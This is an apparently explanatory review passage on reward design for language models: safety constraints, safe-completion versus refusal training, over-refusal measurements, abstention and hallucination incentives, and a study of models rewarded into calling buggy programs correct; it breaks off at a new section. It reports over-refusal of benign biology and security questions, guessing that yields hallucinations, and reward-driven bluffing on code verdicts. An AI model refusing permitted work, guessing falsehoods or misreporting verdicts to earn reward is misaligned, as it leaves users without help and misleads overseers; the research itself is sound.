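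$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. Under this rule the safe partial answer beats the mild violation, because the violation isn't eligible. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, which would satisfy an average limit of zero.

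*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets this limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another later method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

To enforce the average limit, Dai and colleagues multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. During training, the weight rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable one.

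Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from their small model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of that drop is probably due to better prompts, because from the second round the researchers added new prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

Two comparisons by Dai and colleagues test finer signals more directly. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the overall preferences also reduced harm much less. In the second comparison, Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the output of a safety classifier. The cost model had learned from both safe/unsafe labels and rankings of which answer was more harmful. Training with the classifier also reduced harm much less, so the severity rankings seem to have been useful.

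### The controlled comparison

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training by training one model with each method. The two models had a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, and had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour, and sampled four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model then graded every answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

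The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other model on harmless and malicious ones. It was also slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. Since a bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness grade, the small gain on harmless prompts suggests that the two models refused them at similar rates.

On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a full point. This increase is less informative than it seems, because the training had rewarded the same things the scale does. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a reply with safety advice and 3 to one with useful alternatives.

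Three to five outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The proportion of answers they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model. So safety improved slightly overall but more for the worst answers, as one would hope from a penalty that grows with severity.

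The one regression was on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the automatic grader found the safe-completion model slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably minor. The product reward could produce this result, since it can score a helpful answer with a minor violation higher than a safe answer that is not very helpful. Length may also be a cause, because a model that explains and redirects writes more than one that apologises and stops, and so has more chances to break the policy.

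The experiment tests safe-completion training as a whole, which combines the new reward with new example answers and a new set of response types. The researchers didn't report a version with a plain safe/unsafe score, or one that added helpfulness and safety instead of multiplying them, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to grading severity.

OpenAI also tested both models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which only looked dangerous. The models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

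### GPT-5 compared with o3

The differences between OpenAI's released models were larger. According to the automatic grader, GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found it more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. Clearly unsafe answers fell by 50%.

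GPT-5's mistakes on the biological prompts were also less serious. A separate grader rated the potential harm of each unsafe answer from negligible to high, without seeing OpenAI's policy. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts, so it must have made fewer serious mistakes, not just more trivial ones.

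GPT-5 and o3 differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training, so this comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed. A more capable model may be better at working out what a policy allows. OpenAI suggests that stronger models also learn safe completion more effectively.

### Safe completion in 2026

OpenAI has kept the approach. In the "Safe Completions" chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the main measure is the proportion of responses and actions that its policies don't prohibit. OpenAI measures over-refusal separately, and reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer refusals and fewer judgmental caveats.

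According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers if only one of them has been flagged.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from several developers on this kind of behaviour. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Their main score also multiplies safety by helpfulness, but safety is either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 came first with 0.56, and the average was 0.42. No model could reach 1, because a malicious request often allows little safe help. On the dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63.

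Wording still mattered a great deal. Averaged over the models, the answers were all safe in only 53% of the sets of dual-use paraphrases, all unsafe in 21%, and a mix of safe and unsafe in 25%. GPT-5.4 had some of this problem too. The gap between its best and worst scores within a set averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 when the researchers counted just its safe answers. That suggests small changes in wording were moving it between safe and unsafe answers, as they had with o3.

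Uppaal and colleagues also examined high-level answers, the middle option in OpenAI's method. When models answered dual-use questions in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. General answers can still reveal weak points or explain how something dangerous works. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, only 19% of the answers were unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so they may have used general answers for the riskiest questions, which would make such answers look worse than they are. The automatic grader was also less reliable for dual-use answers. Its harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater.

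The researchers then took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked it what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal. In those cases the model could identify the risk but had still failed to keep the dangerous detail out of its first answer.

Safety training can also work in one version of a model and fail in another. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, describes a case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate biological safety filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

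### Over-refusal in current models

Older tests now detect little over-refusal on ordinary topics. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as close to saturated for the six recent models it examined. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

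Biology and computer security are different. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on 36 biological research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the 12 prompts it classes as benign 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the time across all 36 prompts, but they answered the riskier ones as readily as the benign ones. One change to the prompts' framing raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

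On computer security, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

Many current refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that can block a request before the model sees it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* ran 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests through Claude Opus 5. A classifier blocked 794 of them, including 517 that the tests label as harmless, and the model refused another 790. A finer reward for the model's answers couldn't have prevented the 794 blocks, because there were no answers to score.

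Claude Fable 5 had the most extreme results. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), it refused nearly every question on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, leaving only six responses to score. Every refusal was a block with no text. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of the questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

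Anthropic has since adjusted the classifiers, and reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1's classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Because of the model's stronger hacking abilities, the company chose a wider safety margin and expects to keep blocking some harmless requests while it improves the classifiers.

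## Giving wrong answers and "I don't know" the same score

A model may also decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, which researchers call abstention. A coarse reward in safety training can teach a model to decline too often, but the usual scoring of factual questions teaches it to decline too rarely. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns no more than a confident wrong answer.

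In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring is a major reason models still produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

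### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the question, because at least one answer has some chance of being correct.

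Part of the problem arises before any training with rewards. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and some facts in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can correct this, but developers then compare the trained models by accuracy, which favours guessing over answering "I don't know".

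Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column below shows the models' scores with a point subtracted for each wrong answer.

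| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores far higher with the penalty for wrong answers, but a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both.

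These tests influence a model indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. The effect is more direct when developers use the same right-or-wrong score as the reward in training.

### The break-even point

The usual correction is to penalise errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

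$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times c > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At 60%, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With $c = 3$, the break-even point rises to 75%. The same 60% guess earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. An 80% guess earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With no penalty, the break-even point is zero and every guess is worthwhile.

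A trainer can get the same thresholds by giving credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors. If a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which seems to be a slip, and the *Nature* version uses 3.)

No single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but one about how much weight a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some exams for people have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust to each test,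 whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that rarely guesses does best on some tests and one that guesses often does best on others.

They want this change in the main tests that developers already use, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. To show how the incentive works, they gave four models a simple safeguard in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

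When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer interested only in accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard also improved accuracy slightly when the questions stated that there was no penalty, but in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

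The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Training may not fix this easily. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses training prompts that state the threshold and the penalty, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews several such attempts, cites one in which the model's decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold after reinforcement learning. In another, a single model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, while separate models each trained on one penalty did well when the penalty was high. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that with separate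 models, a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to train again.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. They consider only three outcomes, which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess" and makes all errors count as equally bad.

### Two score levels against three

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of scoring. They used GRPO to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from one dataset, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. Another language model graded the answers. The two-level reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward was the same except that abstaining scored 0.

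Suppose a group contains two answers to the same question, "I don't know" and a false statement. With two reward levels, both get −1. Both rewards equal the group's mean, so both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. With three levels, "I don't know" gets 0 and the false statement gets −1, so the mean is −0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, 0.5, gives "I don't know" an advantage of +1 and the false statement −1.

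If the group also includes a correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of +1.41, and the abstention and the falsehood get −0.71 each. The two-level reward then discourages abstaining as much as it discourages the falsehood. It can never favour abstaining, because an abstention always gets the lowest score available. In Wei and colleagues' runs, the abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero.

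With three levels, the effect on an abstention depends on the other answers in its group. The mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention scores 0, so training reinforces it when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and discourages it when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. This is the same 50% break-even point, applied to each question's group of answers.

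The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on the four test sets when the model also received documents from a search. The abstention figures are the total minus the correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The third level reduced wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points but also lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The three-level model is better if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the value of a correct one. A student brainstorming for a quiz might prefer the two-level model, while a doctor checking a dose would want the three-level model.

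The abstentions also seem fairly well chosen. If the only difference between the two models is that one withholds answers the other gives, then about 21% of the withheld answers would have been right, well below the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile. On CRAG questions that almost no training method got right, the three-level model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-level model answered nearly all of them wrong.

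Without search documents, the three-level reward lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen. The two-level reward raised it to 36.7% for Llama and 28.6% for Qwen. The three-level reward still cut wrong answers by more than half for both models.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. If abstaining earns $a$, answering has a higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above $(1+a)/2$. Consistent with this formula, Llama abstained more often as $a$ increased on CRAG with search documents.

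| Score for abstaining | Break-even point | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That is the same scoring the reward uses, so it's unsurprising that 0 did best. A developer who thinks errors are more harmful could reasonably choose +0.5.

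### Grouping "I don't know" with correct answers

The third level isn't always necessary. Binary RAR, the reward that Chen and colleagues used to reduce false statements, has only two levels. Its grader checks only for contradictions with web documents, and "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets 1, like a correct answer.

Before Chen and colleagues trained it this way, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained, even when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Of the PopQA questions it did answer, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3%.

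The model could still produce the answers after training. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess, its PopQA accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. When it was allowed to abstain, its number of correct answers fell, but by less than 15% on each test.

Two-level rewards reduced abstention almost to zero in one experiment and raised it above half in the other. The two studies used different models and training prompts, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. But the opposite directions make sense, because the first reward scores abstentions the same as errors and the second scores them the same as correct answers. Which outcomes share a score can matter more than how many levels the reward has.

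Binary RAR also has a weakness, because it never rewards a correct answer more than an abstention. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p$ for answering and 1 for abstaining, so if it maximised this reward alone, it would answer only when certain.

Two things kept Chen and colleagues' model from abstaining on everything. When a group contains only correct answers and abstentions, every reward is 1 and the policy learns nothing from that group, so training doesn't shift it from correct answers to abstentions. The moderate KL penalty also kept the policy close to the original model, which usually answered, and they credit this penalty with preserving accuracy.

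### When a model abstains too much

The three-level reward can fail too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the score for abstaining in two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, plus "I don't know". As in Wei and colleagues' experiment, correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1.

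| Score for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. But the jump in Granite's abstentions is too large to be chance, and the break-even formula offers a likely explanation. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to abstain on every question once the break-even point passed its overall accuracy. Granite's accuracy was between the thresholds of 37.5% and 50%, and its abstentions rose from 7% at the lower threshold to 78% at the higher one. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds.

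Granite had some ability to separate the questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. When abstaining scored 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right. But it abstained on most of the questions it could have answered correctly, and its accuracy over the whole test fell to 15%.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe another cause, which they call the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than a wrong answer's.

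Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups, as long as it stays above the penalty for an error. When a group has only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them cancels out, as it did with the penalties of 5 and 20 for harmful answers. An abstention that scores −0.9 is reinforced as strongly as one that scores 0.

As the policy abstains more, fewer groups contain a correct answer whose higher reward would discourage abstaining. Once it abstains every time, all its rewards are equal, so no group provides a training signal and further training can't get the policy to answer again. In Gao and colleagues' runs, this happened at the smallest batch size, 64. At batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy still dropped early on.

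A model that learns early in training to abstain on everything can miss out on answers it could have learned to give. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of the NaturalQuestions test right and 55.3% wrong. With a point off for each error, that is worse than abstaining on every question. After training with a two-level reward, the same model got 56.3% right. At that accuracy, answering every question would score better than abstaining on all of them, even with the penalty.

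### Rewarding abstention only when every answer is wrong

Gao and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the policy seems able to answer the question. If at least one answer in the group is correct, abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers still get −1.

Wei and colleagues had tried something similar. They sampled 256 answers to each question before training, and rewarded abstention on questions where none was correct. This didn't improve on the three-level reward, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training. KARL instead decides whether to reward abstention from each new group of answers sampled during training.

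The next table compares the advantage of an abstention under the four rewards, after division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Group with one wrong answer and one abstention | Group with one correct answer and one abstention | Group with one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, abstention scored as an error | 0 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Three levels | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two levels, abstention scored as correct | +1 | 0 | +0.71 |
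| KARL | +1 | −1 | −0.71 |

The second part of the remedy changes the reward during training. In the first stage, half the questions use a two-level reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Groups of only wrong answers and abstentions then don't push the policy toward abstaining, so it can improve its answers first. The other half use KARL's conditional reward, so that the policy doesn't stop abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the conditional reward.

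On NaturalQuestions, the results were as follows.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, two-level reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, two-level reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
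| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Both models gave more correct answers with KARL than with the three-level reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rate KARL higher on a reliability score that penalises both errors and excessive caution. On a simpler score that gives 1 for a correct answer and $-c$ for an error, KARL beats the three-level reward only if $c$ is below 1.5 for Llama and below about 0.75 for Qwen. At $c = 1$, the three-level reward therefore scores higher for Qwen, even though Qwen abstained 83% of the time with it.

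KARL penalises abstaining if at least one answer in the group is correct, even if the policy was lucky and would usually be wrong. This probably accounts for some of the additional errors.

The two-stage schedule seems to matter more than the conditional reward. When Gao and colleagues used the conditional reward from the beginning, Llama got 36.0% of questions right and abstained on 50.0%, close to the three-level result. The schedule also needs the right mix of rewards in its first stage. When every question in that stage used the two-level reward, the policy stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because the policy never sampled an abstention to reward.

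Excessive caution also spread to other kinds of questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% after training with the three-level reward, and it abstained on 28.1% of the problems. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5% and it abstained on 11.3%. Wei and colleagues did not find this problem on school mathematics, where their three-level model abstained on only 2.7% of the questions and was slightly more accurate than before training.

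Other researchers are trying different fixes. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed score of 0 for abstaining with one that falls gradually as the policy's estimated chance of being right increases. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives the collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. Its fix resembles an earlier method that asks the model to report its confidence, then scores both the answer and the confidence.

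Some models have the opposite problem and abstain so rarely that a reward for abstaining has nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues found this with Granite, which said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time on open-ended mathematics problems before training. Reinforcement learning with a score of −0.25 for abstaining raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained.

The researchers then taught the model to abstain before the reinforcement learning, by training it on a set of medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its accuracy also fell, to 35%.

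## Paying for a verdict without checking it

A trainer can reward "I don't know" without checking anything, because it makes no claim about the question. Some training methods also reward claims without checking them. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the bug. But passing tests can't prove that a program is correct, so a trainer who bases rewards on tests will also reward the answer "correct" when the program has a bug that the tests miss.

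Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to call buggy programs correct. They trained small models on Python functions, half of them correct and half with one inserted bug, using these payments:

| The model's answer | Payment on a correct program | Payment on a buggy program |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | $b$ | $b$ |
| "Buggy", with an input that exposes a bug | Cannot happen | $r$ |
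| "Buggy", with an input that doesn't | 0 | 0 |

One function should compute a term of an arithmetic sequence, but it uses $n-2$ where it needs $n-1$. Asked for the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that answers "buggy" and supplies this input earns a reward of $r$. A model that answers "correct" earns $b$, the same reward it would earn for giving that answer if the function worked.

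The payment $b$ is a category-level reward because every "correct" verdict earns it, whether the verdict is true or false. The payment $r$ is a per-instance reward because it depends on whether the input exposes a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov had tests that could catch every inserted bug, but left them out of the reward so that each buggy program stood in for one with a bug that tests miss.

A bluff here is a "correct" verdict on a buggy program, and an attempt is a "buggy" verdict with a proposed input. Honesty is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy when it gives its most probable answer. A model that called every program buggy would score 100% on honesty, so the score should be interpreted alongside the model's verdicts on correct programs.

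### When bluffing pays more

Take a buggy program and a GRPO group of $n$ answers, of which $k$ are attempts and the rest are bluffs. A bluff always earns $b$. An attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, so it earns $pr$ on average. Subtracting the group's mean reward from each of these gives the average advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

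The mix of answers affects the size of the advantages but not their signs. Training favours attempts if $pr$ is greater than $b$, and bluffs if it is smaller, so the threshold is

$$\frac{pr}{b} = 1$$

This is the break-even calculation for abstaining, except that the certain payment now goes to the bluff.

If attempts succeed 77% of the time, training favours them only when $r$ is more than $1/0.77$, or about 1.3, times $b$. When $b$ is 0.6, $r$ must exceed about 0.78. At $r = 0.62$, a successful attempt earns slightly more than a bluff, but attempts average only 0.48, so training favours bluffing. At $r = 0.97$, attempts average 0.75, so training favours them.

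Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles because they could generate as many as they needed and check every answer exactly. The model gets a set of facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. "Derivable" corresponds to "correct" and earns 1 with a valid proof and $b$ without one. "Underivable" earns $r$ if the model also lists everything that follows from the facts and rules, with reasons, and the list passes a check. A bluff is answering "derivable" when the goal doesn't follow. Before reinforcement learning, the model's attempts succeeded 77% of the time on the easier task, where proofs are two levels deep, and 66% of the time on the harder one, where they are three levels deep.

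They tested the threshold in seven set-ups: four with the logic model, two with code models and one with a model that could abstain on school mathematics. A run counted as collapsed if it ended at most 20% honest, and as surviving if it ended at least 60% honest. Every run with $pr/b$ at or below 0.8 collapsed, and none above 1 did. Between those values, the outcome varied. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Many results near the threshold each come from only one or two runs.

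*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent paper on a maze task, also found that training works when the reward for a safe fallback is lower than the policy's success rate.

The threshold also depends on leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. They calculate that including the division would lower the threshold to about $r = b$ on the easier task, but they did not train a model to check. If $r$ is just above $b$, the bluffs and successful attempts in a group earn almost equal rewards, and the division turns the tiny difference into a strong push toward attempting.

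### The pull from correct programs

The calculation so far leaves out the correct programs in the training set. On these, "correct" gets a reward of $b$ and "buggy" gets zero, so training rightly pushes the policy toward "correct". But the same weights produce the verdict on every program, so this push also makes "correct" more likely on buggy programs.

Suppose the two kinds of program are equally common, and an update on one kind moves the verdict on the other by the same amount. An attempt earns $pr - b$ more than a bluff on a buggy program, while "correct" earns $b$ more than "buggy" on a correct program. Honesty then rises only if $pr - b$ is greater than $b$, which means $pr/b$ must exceed 2 instead of 1.

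For code, Bottman and Oblomkov's general condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{buggy}}}$$

$\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of attempts, weighted toward programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Each $W$ is the sum of $q(1-q)$ over the programs of one kind, where $q$ is the probability that the model answers "buggy". A program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split on it, and nothing if the model always gives the same verdict, because its groups then contain no other verdict to compare.

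The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. It was 0.89 for one code model, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, and 0.99 for the other, Phi-3.5-mini. Updates therefore moved each model's verdicts on the two kinds of program almost together. The two $W$ totals were about equal, so $\kappa$ was 0.92 and 0.98, respectively. Honesty should rise from the start only if $pr/b$ is above about 2.1, where $p$ is the ordinary success rate. This condition is approximate because it assumes small training steps and replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages.

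The pull fades because the model soon learns to call correct programs correct almost every time. Those programs then stop contributing to $W_{\text{correct}}$, and $\kappa$ falls toward zero, leaving only the comparison of $pr$ with $b$. A run that starts between the two thresholds should therefore move toward bluffing at first and then recover.

With $pr/b$ at 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder's honesty fell from 66% to 26% after 10 steps and to 0% after 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's honesty fell from 65% to 7% and recovered to 49% over 200 steps. The honesty score counts only a model's most probable answer, so a model at 0% can still occasionally sample an attempt, which training can then reinforce. Neither model had reached 60% when training ended, so the runs support the predicted fall and recovery better than they support the claim that honesty eventually prevails.

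On the easier logic task, the dips were shallow. Runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then ended between 94% and 98%. In one of them, the condition for rising honesty first held at about step 13, but honesty in the training samples didn't start rising until step 34. Part of the delay comes from the optimiser, which moves the weights along a running average of recent updates, so early updates still affect later steps.

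Bottman and Oblomkov also trained Qwen2.5-Coder once at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which removes the pull. Honesty rose immediately, reaching 92% after 10 steps. But by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy, though it had called 80% of them correct before training. The pull that causes the dip also prevents this mistake.

### A checker against a lottery

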